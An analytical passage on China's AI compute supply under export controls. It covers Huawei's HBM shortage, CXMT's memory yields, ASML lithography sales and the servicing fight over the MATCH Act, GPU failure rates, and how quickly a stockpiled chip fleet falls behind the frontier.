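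How much this matters depends on the task. When a language model answers a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt in a stage called prefill. It can work on many words at once, so it does a lot of calculation for each piece of data it reads from memory. In the next stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must reread the model's weights and the record of the conversation for each token.

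If a chip must read 80 gigabytes from memory for each decoding step, the 950PR, at 1.6 terabytes a second, can complete at most 20 steps a second. The 910C can complete at most 40 and the 950DT 50. One step can serve many users at once, so a chip may generate many more tokens than this each second, but the ratio between the chips stays the same as long as memory speed is the limit.

Huawei therefore designed the 950PR for prefill and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decoding. An operator with both chips can split the work between them. The redesign saved Huawei from leaving hundreds of thousands of logic dies unused, but the 950PR is more specialised as a result, so an operator with mostly 950PRs will be short of decoding capacity.

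### Why 1.5 million chips are so little computing power

Huawei's output of 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 is only 3.8% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and its average chip has less than a sixth of the processing power (0.6 H100-equivalents, compared with 3.9 for Nvidia's). Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

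The comparison understates the drawbacks of the redesign because it counts the 950PR and the 950DT each as half an H100, although the 950DT has two and a half times the 950PR's bandwidth.

The old reserve contributed more to this total than you would expect from the number of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100, so the 430,000 built in 2026 provide roughly 340,000 H100-equivalents, almost two-fifths of Huawei's output. That is a little over half the computing power of the 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would have made about 120,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's output would have been nearly 200 times as large. The reserve, the smuggled memory and the redesign together reduced that ratio to about 25.

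### CXMT's slow start in HBM

Chinese memory makers were not ready when the reserve ran down. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect that number to reach nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator that uses it, so much of the 2026 increase would come too late for that year's accelerators.

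Most of the HBM that CXMT starts to make also fails. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues modelled its yield for stacks of eight HBM3 dies. They assumed that about 35% of the output survives wafer production and 70% of that survives stacking and packaging, which leaves about 25%. Thin dies can crack, warp or bond badly during stacking, and taller stacks are harder to make. CXMT had stockpiled machines before the 2024 controls, but it still had to learn how to use them for HBM.

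Forecasts of its output have varied widely as a result. In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula expected Chinese firms to make about seven million units of HBM that year, enough for 600,000 accelerators. They call the units dies, but their arithmetic works only if they mean stacks. Their forecast is more than three times SemiAnalysis's forecast of two million. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 accelerators for Huawei is closer to what the lower forecast implies.

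CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. An ordinary DRAM wafer gives it more than three times as many bits as an HBM wafer, at a higher profit margin, according to Wang and colleagues. The company planned to invest 29.5 billion yuan ($4.1 billion) from its stock-market listing, and its prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to expand HBM production anyway, partly because they assume the Chinese government will press it to.

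By late August CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a more advanced type, and Alibaba's chip unit and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it (Reuters, *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*). Two months later, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company would go into production even though as few as 20% of the chips were usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. As of 25 November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). That leaves some doubt about how many of the 240,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate contain Chinese memory.

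Rising prices reflect how scarce HBM has become in China. In September, China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reported that Huawei had raised the price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan ($37,000). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who said that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 within a year. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, more than two-fifths of the card's price.

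Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to anonymous sources whose account Stan relays. Neither Korean company can legally sell that memory to China. Huawei is also developing its own HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a design with twice as many data pins per unit area as the chips those two companies now mass-produce. More pins could let the memory move more data at once, but Huawei would still need a factory that can stack the dies reliably.

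Huawei's memory reserve ran out before Chinese HBM could replace it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under one million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, slightly more than its entire output in 2026. To keep production at its 2026 level until then, Huawei would need more smuggled memory or more chips that use slower memory. Its published plans through 2029 include no more such chips. Without either, the fall in output that SemiAnalysis forecast for 2026 could come in 2027.

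## Do stockpiled lithography machines keep working after a cut-off?

Lithography machines aren't used up in making chips, as Huawei's memory stacks are, so a chipmaker that buys enough of them before a cut-off could keep producing long afterwards. Chinese firms bought them in large numbers from 2022 to 2025, mostly from ASML. But the machines need constant servicing, spare parts, software and chemicals, and foreign companies still supply much of this. Since April 2026 the US Congress has been considering a law that would stop those companies from doing so.

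### How much a fleet of machines can produce

If lithography is the slowest step in a factory, the factory can make

*W* = *n* × *u* × *r* / *k*

wafers a month. Here *n* is the number of lithography machines, *u* is the share of the time they run, *r* is the number of wafer passes one machine could make in a month without stopping, and *k* is the number of passes each wafer needs. Take an invented factory with 20 machines that could each make 100,000 passes a month. If they run 90% of the time and each wafer needs 40 passes, the factory makes 45,000 wafers a month, or 540,000 a year. If repairs take longer and the machines run only 60% of the time, output falls to 30,000 a month.

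Lithography machines add to the supply of chips every month, while a stockpile of AI chips provides a fixed amount of computing power. Poor servicing is likely to reduce the machines' output well before it stops them.

Chinese factories need an especially large number of machines to make advanced chips because, without EUV, they have to print the finest layers in several passes, which raises *k*. Immersion DUV machines are the best for this. They hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns than "dry" machines can.

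### The rush for Dutch machines

In January 2023, ASML expected to sell about €2.2 billion ($2.36 billion) of goods and services to China that year, or 14% of its revenue. By the end of July, China had already imported $2.58 billion of Dutch lithography machines, 64.8% more than in the same months of 2022, according to customs data reported in *Chinese imports of ASML lithography chip-making machines have surged* (Shen, 2023). Imports in July alone were $626 million, nearly eight times the July 2022 figure. A Dutch rule requiring licences for the most advanced DUV machines was due to take effect on 1 September.

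ASML's existing licences let it keep shipping until the end of 2023. In November China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines worth $762.7 million, more than eleven times the value a year earlier. (TechNode (2023) gives the total as $7.627 billion, which would mean an average of $477 million per machine.) The average price rose from $32 million in October to about $48 million in November, which suggests that Chinese firms were receiving more advanced models as the deadline approached.

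Purchases stayed high after the deadline. The table's figures on machines come from a 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that studies competition with China. The revenue figures come from Caixin Global (2026), The Next Web and ASML's forecast for 2026.

| Year | China's share of ASML's immersion machines | Share of all its lithography machines | Share of its revenue |
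|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 29% | – |
| 2023 | 45% | 44% | 29% |
| 2024 | 70% | 59% | 36% |
| 2025 | – | – | 33% |
| 2026 (forecast) | – | – | 20% |

China's share of revenue is lower than its share of machines because it can't buy EUV machines, the most expensive kind. The revenue share also varies from quarter to quarter. TrendForce reports that it rose from 27% to 42% between the second and third quarters of 2025. ASML had expected China to provide a little over a quarter of its machine sales that year, and later wrote in its annual report that its DUV business there had been stronger than anticipated.

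The 2025 figure may not be comparable with the one for 2024. Tom's Hardware also gives 33% for 2025, but it gives 41% for 2024 and describes both as shares of machines sold. The committee's 59% for 2024 rules out that description, so the Tom's Hardware figures are probably shares of ASML's revenue from machines, excluding servicing. In that case, ASML's machine sales to China fell only from about €8.9 billion to €8.1 billion, based on the worldwide sales reported in ASML (2026).

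A larger fall seems likely in 2026. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its total sales (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). China would then spend €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion, compared with about €10.2 billion in 2024, if worldwide sales match the company's January forecast of €34 billion to €39 billion.

### Were Chinese firms stockpiling?

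The machines that arrived in late 2023 can't have been a response to the Dutch rule, because ASML took about 18 months to fill an order at the time. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a researcher at a Berlin think tank, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese firms must have ordered them in the second or third quarter of 2022. That was before the American controls of October 2022 and most of a year before the Dutch government announced its own. The buyers may have foreseen restrictions, since Washington had blacklisted SMIC in 2020. But by 2023 they could do little more than press ASML to deliver sooner.

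Many of the machines also had nothing to do with AI. China bought 64% of ASML's dry lithography machines in 2024, which mainly make older kinds of chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Chinese firms were building factories for their machines, too. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that factory construction would support Chinese demand in 2027 and beyond.

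The purchases of one older immersion machine, the NXT:1980i, look more like a precaution. The Dutch government blocked three better models in late 2023. The committee found that Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero, while orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Some buyers must have been replacing the models they could no longer get. Still, the NXT:1980i can make 7-nanometre chips, the class SMIC makes for Huawei, though less efficiently, and most Chinese factories could still buy it legally. Buyers were also unusually free to order ahead of need, because state-owned firms provided 69% of the five largest equipment makers' revenue from China in 2024.

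As far as outsiders can tell, most of this was therefore early buying rather than stockpiling. The distinction matters less for machines than for memory, because a machine that starts work before a cut-off can keep making chips after it. Leaving a machine uninstalled could even be a mistake, because someone has to install and calibrate it, and a foreign supplier may not be allowed to do so after a cut-off.

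### How gaps between the allies' rules helped

The United States began restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to all of China in October 2022, but the Dutch limits did not take full effect until January 2024. In those 15 months, ASML could deliver machines that Chinese firms had already ordered, though there was not enough time to fill new orders. If the Netherlands had acted at the same time as the United States and blocked existing orders, the most advanced machines delivered to China in 2023 would have stayed in Europe.

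The allies also disagreed about which firms to restrict. Dutch and Japanese suppliers usually need no American licence to sell to blacklisted Chinese chipmakers. The committee compared sales in 2022 and 2024 to Chinese firms that were already under some American restriction at the time. Sales by the three big American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, fell by 56% to $786 million. Sales by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively. Tokyo Electron may have won some of that business from its American competitors, but ASML probably did not, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines.

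Blacklisting individual firms had a similar weakness inside China. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's sales to firms already under restriction fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all the Chinese firms that Washington had restricted by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that orders moved to newer companies doing the same work, some of which Washington did not restrict until December 2024. The committee does not allege that any of these sales broke the law.

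SMIC could still buy American equipment after the US blacklisted it, because officials planned to refuse only machines "uniquely required" for the most advanced chips. One equipment maker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or had gone back to the applicant without a decision. Another maker won approval for 39 of its 66 applications. The committee thinks these licences very likely excluded the most advanced machines. SMIC could still have used some of the equipment for advanced chips, since many machines work for both old and new designs.

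CXMT also got help from Changxin Jidian, a company with the same ultimate owner that was not under American restrictions. Four of the five equipment makers counted CXMT as a major customer, and all five sold to Changxin Jidian. The committee says the two companies support each other's work.

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Their spending in 2024 made up 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue.

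### What would fail first

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. American law already bars the three American equipment makers from providing these services at advanced Chinese factories without a licence. Dutch and Japanese companies can still service machines at those factories, including models their governments no longer let them sell there.

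After a cut-off, a factory would first run short of whatever it uses up fastest and can't buy elsewhere. One candidate is photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats a wafer before each exposure. It degrades in storage, so a factory can't keep many years' supply. Another is the excimer laser that provides a DUV machine's light, since it needs fresh gas and eventually has to be replaced. The usual laser suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. Lenses and mirrors last much longer but are far harder to replace, because even ASML depends on a single supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany.

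The cover-time formula applies to each spare part separately, and a machine can run only as long as the part with the shortest cover time lasts. A firm with a five-year supply of lasers but a six-month supply of an essential sensor could keep the machine running for six months.

Some experts told ChinaTalk that all the advanced machines would stop working within a year of losing foreign service. But ChinaTalk expects Chinese factories to keep running, partly because most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally, and the factories could hire them if those companies had to leave. Only some specialised jobs require engineers from abroad.

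The American withdrawal is some evidence against a sudden collapse. SMIC has kept making advanced chips without regular service from the American companies, and SemiAnalysis expected its advanced capacity to grow by a third in 2026. However, Tokyo Electron and Chinese firms make substitutes for many American machines, and some parts and services may have reached SMIC under licence. Nobody makes a substitute for ASML's immersion machines in volume, so losing Dutch service would probably do more harm.

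Factories could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines. Suppose a firm has 100 identical machines, each with five parts that nobody in China can make, and each year one machine in five loses one of those parts. If the firm scraps every machine that fails, it has 33 left after five years. But a machine with a broken laser still has good lenses. If the 20 failures in the first year are spread evenly over the five parts, engineers can build 16 working machines out of the 20 broken ones. The firm then loses only 4% of its machines a year and has 82 left after five years.

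Rebuilding real machines would be harder, because models differ and engineers would have to realign the optics. Machines bought to make older chips would help, because a factory that makes car chips may own the same NXT:1980i that another uses for AI chips, and the government could order it to give up parts or whole machines. Chinese firms also buy used equipment. Of the 42 lithography machines that China imported in November 2023, 11 reportedly came from second-hand dealers. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that owners are upgrading older DUV machines through the grey market, which suggests that some owners already work on them without ASML.

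### What Chinese suppliers can replace

Chinese companies are strongest in etching and deposition. According to ChinaTalk, their machines are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they might work more slowly, and China could not immediately build enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's. Unauthorised suppliers also use leaked designs to copy foreign parts. RSLaser, a Beijing company, could supply replacement DUV light sources. Zhuhai Cornerstone, part of the state-owned equipment group SiCarrier, began making chemicals such as photoresist in 2022, but it is unclear whether it could supply the most advanced factories.

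China is much further behind in complete lithography machines. A 2015 government roadmap called for domestic immersion machines by 2025. When the committee published its findings that year, no Chinese firm had a commercially viable one, although SMIC was reportedly testing a prototype from a SiCarrier subsidiary. Chinese firms supplied 14% of the domestic market for all chipmaking equipment in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, but most of the gain was outside lithography. In October 2026, Fouquet said Chinese lithography makers had made no marked progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

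ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further restrictions would motivate Chinese firms to develop their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so. The committee replies that Beijing already spends so heavily on equipment makers that they may be unable to absorb more money. Both could be right, because Chinese lithography makers may lack customers more than they lack money. A factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its output on an unproven Chinese machine, but it would have to take that risk if its ASML machines started to fail. Even then, Chinese lithography makers would still lack the necessary optics, and more demand for their machines wouldn't quickly fix that.

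AI chips would probably be among the last products affected. Huawei needs only a small share of SMIC's advanced capacity for its logic dies, and the government could reserve the best machines for them. Memory is more exposed, because CXMT must greatly expand its production of HBM. If that expansion requires new foreign machines, keeping the old ones running would not be enough.

### The dispute over servicing

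ASML runs a repair centre in Beijing, and in 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee examined. ASML still serviced machines in China, because most of its shipments leave from the Netherlands and need only Dutch approval. When the United States extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

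Members of both parties introduced a bill in April 2026 to close this gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), in its original form, would give allied governments 150 days to adopt controls equivalent to America's. They would have to ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China, except to existing factories that foreign companies own and run. They would also have to refuse licences for servicing machines at factories that make advanced chips or belong to firms such as SMIC, CXMT and Huawei. If an ally didn't comply, the United States would itself impose the same controls on that country's companies.

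The bill defines servicing broadly, to include repair, calibration, software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and installation. A Chinese firm with an uninstalled machine could therefore lose the supplier's help in setting it up. ChinaTalk thinks the language leaves open whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers, but the original text seems to cover them, because it bars the listed factories from receiving nearly all equipment and components with any link to American technology. Enforcement is less certain, and ChinaTalk expects the administration to do little beyond the minimum.

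The drafters anticipated a rush of buying before the deadline. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but would first have to certify that the delay served national security despite the risk of further stockpiling, and report what they had done to prevent such stockpiling. Even with the extension, buyers would have 240 days in total, too short for a new order if ASML still took 18 months to fill one. Chinese firms could use the time to receive machines they had already ordered and to store spare parts, which are easier to ship.

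The Dutch government objects above all to the bill's reach beyond American borders. Its foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said in late November that he would raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Supporters of the bill answer that American companies have already given up this business while foreign competitors keep it.

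ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is close to everything it expects to sell in China in 2026. Most of the lost sales would be of new machines. Servicing and upgrades worldwide made up 25% of ASML's sales in 2025, so ChinaTalk's figure of as much as 25% of a company's income from servicing in China alone is too high for ASML. Subtracting ASML's estimated machine sales in China from its total sales there suggests that servicing and upgrades in China brought in only €1 billion to €1.5 billion in 2024, or about 4% to 5% of its total revenue.

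TrendForce reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. Its supporters have since tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to pass before the end of 2026. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the proposal was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. Gallego still expects enough support in Congress for tighter limits on China's access to chip technology. In the meantime, ASML can keep servicing the machines it has sold in China, and Chinese firms have more time to store parts.

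## How long can an AI project run on the chips it holds?

An AI project that loses its chip supplier could keep most of its chips running for years, because few of them break, but it would fall behind its rivals much sooner. If the leading developers double their computing power every six months, the computing power of a project that can't grow halves relative to theirs in that time, even if every chip still works.

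### What the reserve has to cover

The cover-time formula used earlier for memory stacks also works for finished chips. In yearly figures, a project that holds *R* chips in reserve, needs *N* new ones a year and gets *q* a year from domestic factories can last

*T* = *R* / (*N* − *q*)

years. A project with one million chips in reserve and a need for one million a year can last one year if domestic factories make nothing, and two years if they make half a million.

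The reserve and the domestic output have to be measured in the same unit. Huawei's average chip in 2026 has about 0.6 times the processing power of an H100, so half a million of them replace only 300,000 H100s, which cuts the cover time from two years to 17 months. A growing need shortens it further. If the need starts at one million chips a year and doubles every year, a reserve of one million lasts nine months without domestic output. A reserve of ten million lasts three years, compared with ten years if the need stayed at one million a year.

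The hard part of estimating how long a reserve will last is deciding what the project needs. Unlike a stored memory stack, a finished chip computes for years after it leaves the reserve, so a project that runs out of spare chips can keep working but can no longer grow or replace broken chips. Suppose a project has a million chips running and 100,000 in reserve. The reserve lasts more than three years if the project only replaces the 3% of chips that fail each year, but seven weeks if it doubles its fleet every year.

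A stock of chips shrinks as the project uses up its reserve and as working chips fail. Obsolescence doesn't reduce the number of chips, but it makes the working ones less competitive as rivals install better ones.

### How often do chips fail?

The best-known figures on chip failures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Those 220 faults amount to 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year. Including Meta's smaller categories of chip fault would raise the rate to 11%.

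Far fewer chips than that failed permanently. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta counted interrupted jobs, and that most memory errors disappear after the chip switches to a spare row of memory and restarts. According to *Leto* (2026), ByteDance engineers resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs just by restarting on the same hardware. Many of the others may have needed only a reset or a software fix. The 9% figure is best read as an upper bound on the share of chips a project loses to these two faults.

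Meta has since reported 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 chips (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). Memory (HBM) faults caused 22.9% of them and processor faults 7.4%. If each server holds eight chips, these faults affected about 3% of chips a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate. Nearly all of the improvement was in the processors, whose fault rate fell from about 6% to 0.8% a year, while the memory fault rate fell only from 3% to 2.4%. Meta credits its earlier repairs and its practice of quickly isolating chips that misbehave. An isolated chip can't interrupt the job again, but the project still loses the use of it, so the chips' reliability may have improved less than the fault rate did.

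Operators replace even fewer chips. Zeoli cites figures from Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, where engineers replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year. Because the H100 rate comes from only two replacements, the true rate could easily be as high as 3%. Delta's chips were also lightly used. An earlier study of the cluster, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), found that its A100s were busy about half the time and its H100s about a fifth.

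A range of 1% to 3% a year therefore seems reasonable for chips in heavy use, with 9% as a pessimistic case. Long service lives support this range. The French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its chips heavily for five or six years and then for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Zeoli notes that Google's cloud business retired its P100s nine years after their launch, and not because they had stopped working.

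Losses could rise after a cut-off, because all these operators could call on their suppliers for repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which the vendor had to repair. That rate presumably covers whole servers rather than chips alone. A Chinese operator without access to the vendor would have to make those repairs itself or write the hardware off. Newer chips may also be more fragile. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of memory had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s with 40 gigabytes.

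### Falling behind without losing chips

Even at the pessimistic rate, with 9% of chips failing each year, a fleet lasts a long time if its task stays the same, such as running one existing model for a fixed number of users. The share of chips still working after *t* years is 0.91^*t*, which falls to half after about seven years.

The result is very different if the project wants to keep up with the frontier. If computing power at the frontier doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of 4^*t* in *t* years, and the fleet's share of it shrinks to 0.91^*t* / 4^*t* of its starting value. The share halves in 5.6 months. It would halve in six months even if no chip failed, so failures shorten the time by less than two weeks.

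*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation for data centres in space, where replacing old chips is also difficult. The fleet's power relative to the frontier shrinks as e^(−(λ + *g*)*t*), where λ is the failure rate and *g* is the rate of progress. Summed over all future years, this comes to 1/(λ + *g*). With 9% annual failures and a six-month doubling, λ is 0.094 and *g* is 1.386, which gives about eight months. All the work the fleet will ever do, measured against the frontier at the time, therefore equals about eight months of work at its starting relative power.

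A doubling time of six months is at the fast end of the estimates. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite studies in which the computing power AI models demand doubles every six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, or doubling every six months, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Total AI computing capacity grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Individual chips improve more slowly still. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit processing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years.

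The table shows what each of these rates does to a fleet that loses 9% of its chips a year.

| Compared with | Doubling time | Fleet's relative power halves after | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed task | – | 7.3 years | 83% |
| The same number of new Nvidia chips | 1.43 years | 14 months | 31% |
| The frontier, slower estimate | 10 months | 9 months | 16% |
| The frontier, faster estimate | 6 months | 5.6 months | 5% |

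### Belfield's case that chips are hard to stockpile

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which the countries that make advanced chips would sell them only to states that accept international safeguards on frontier AI. The threat to withhold chips would be weak if a state could stockpile them and then leave the agreement. Belfield argues that such chips are "hard to stockpile" because new generations outdate them within years or even months, so a company has to keep buying to stay competitive.

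Belfield models the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. On stockpiling, the comparison supports Belfield's case, because a store of chips loses its competitive value as rivals buy more, while enriched uranium stays just as useful in a bomb however much a rival enriches.

Belfield puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations and thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 is possible by 2030. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion operations a second. If a project with one million H100s gets 40% of that speed in practice, it could repeat the GPT-4 run in 14 hours, but the 2030 run would take 16 years.

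The argument depends on computing power continuing to drive progress. Belfield openly assumes this and accepts that the proposals would be much less appealing if larger runs stopped producing better models or if algorithms became much more efficient. The argument also depends on how long the project has to last. On the fast estimate, a project that matched the frontier at the cut-off would still have almost a quarter of the frontier's computing power a year later. That may be enough for a project planned to finish within the year, but not for one meant to compete for a decade.

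### Do cheaper models make old chips more useful?

Old chips can do more as software improves. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If the entire decline came from software that runs on any chip, a stockpiled fleet could do 13 times as much each year as the year before, which would easily make up for its broken chips.

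A stockpiler would get only part of the gain, though. Some of it comes from cheaper hardware, probably a small part, since Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score falls six times as fast as the cost of computing. Some may come from shrinking profit margins, which don't help anyone who runs their own chips. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies charge a premium when a level of performance is new and lose it as competitors catch up. The decline in cost also slows as a level of performance ages, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Some techniques also need newer chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia added native support for numbers shorter than eight bits in 2024, so the H100 and H200 lack it and gain less from software that uses such numbers.

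Other measurements show a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use so many more tokens. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about a threefold to a thousandfold decline per year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

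A simple model shows why the rate matters. Suppose a project has 1/*k* of the computing power that the frontier developers needed to reach some capability, and better software divides the requirement by *a* each year. The project can then reach the same capability

*L* = ln *k* / ln *a*

years after they did. With a tenth of the computing power, it would be 11 months behind if the requirement fell 13-fold a year, and more than three years behind if it only halved. If the requirement didn't fall, the project would never get there on its existing chips. This applies prices for running models to the cost of training them, which may not fall at the same rate.

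Better software weakens Belfield's argument when the goal is a fixed capability, such as a model good enough for a particular military or industrial job. It helps much less when a project must reach a capability before its rivals. Frontier developers can usually run the same software on far more chips, so the project's share of effective computing power still shrinks. A project with better algorithms than its rivals could prevent this only while it kept those algorithms secret.

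### Putting the chips into one project

A government can also respond by taking chips from many companies and giving them to one. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that concentrating chips this way matters more than how many a country has in total. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. By concentrating its chips, China could still match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips, and perhaps keep pace until runs reached 300,000 or 500,000.

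Its count for China was probably too high. It included 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025, but SemiAnalysis later put Huawei's shipments in those years at 1.3 million. The main point still holds with a lower count. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, as the median estimate suggests, the country had about two million H100-equivalents, and a fifth of that would have been 400,000.

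There is little public sign that China has concentrated its chips on this scale. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This is only weak evidence that China has no such project, because a large project could be spread over several sites, and CSIS expects Beijing to hide one if it can, for instance among aluminium smelters that already use a lot of electricity.

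Concentrating a country's chips in one project raises that project's computing power only once. Suppose China's leading developer uses 10% of the country's AI chips and the government raises that to 80%. The developer's computing power rises eightfold, or three doublings. That matches 18 months of growth at the frontier if frontier computing power doubles every six months, and 30 months if it doubles every ten. After that, the project has almost no chips left to take over. CSIS similarly expects the approach to fail once a single model requires millions of chips. The American government could also concentrate its country's chips, and it has more of them.

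Combining the chips is also difficult. In most large training runs, all the chips work in step, and Meta's Llama 3 engineers found that one slow chip could slow down thousands of others. A Chinese project using a mix of H800s, H20s, smuggled H100s and Huawei's Ascends would have to balance the work between types or keep the types apart. Leaving the chips in separate data centres avoids moving them but slows communication. In Meta's network, a signal between data centres takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack.

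### Training a model and serving its users

Failures also waste a larger share of computing time in a very large training run, even though hardly any chips are permanently lost. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with about 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes and recovery takes up to 10 minutes, so an ordinary run does useful work only 44% of the time. Meta's solution raises this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups, so that the others can continue while one recovers. Meta has published the method, so a project under sanctions could copy it.

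Such a project also needs chips on standby to replace those that stop working. Cui and colleagues project that a large system would need 5% to 20% more hardware than the job requires.

Broken and ageing chips disrupt serving users less than they disrupt training. A developer runs many separate copies of a model, each on one or a few servers, so when a server breaks the other copies keep running. Old chips are also good enough for much of this work. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes serving a model with 70 billion parameters on second-hand data-centre chips that cost about $60 each. Operators often use their newest chips for training and move older ones to serving, according to *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026).

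Rental prices show how long a chip can remain useful. Zeoli reports that Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, still rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The investor Michael Burry had argued that such chips have an economic life of only two or three years because better ones replace them, while their owners spread the cost over five or six. A country under embargo would have fewer of those better chips, so its old ones would hold their value longer, as the rising price of H200s on China's unofficial market suggests.

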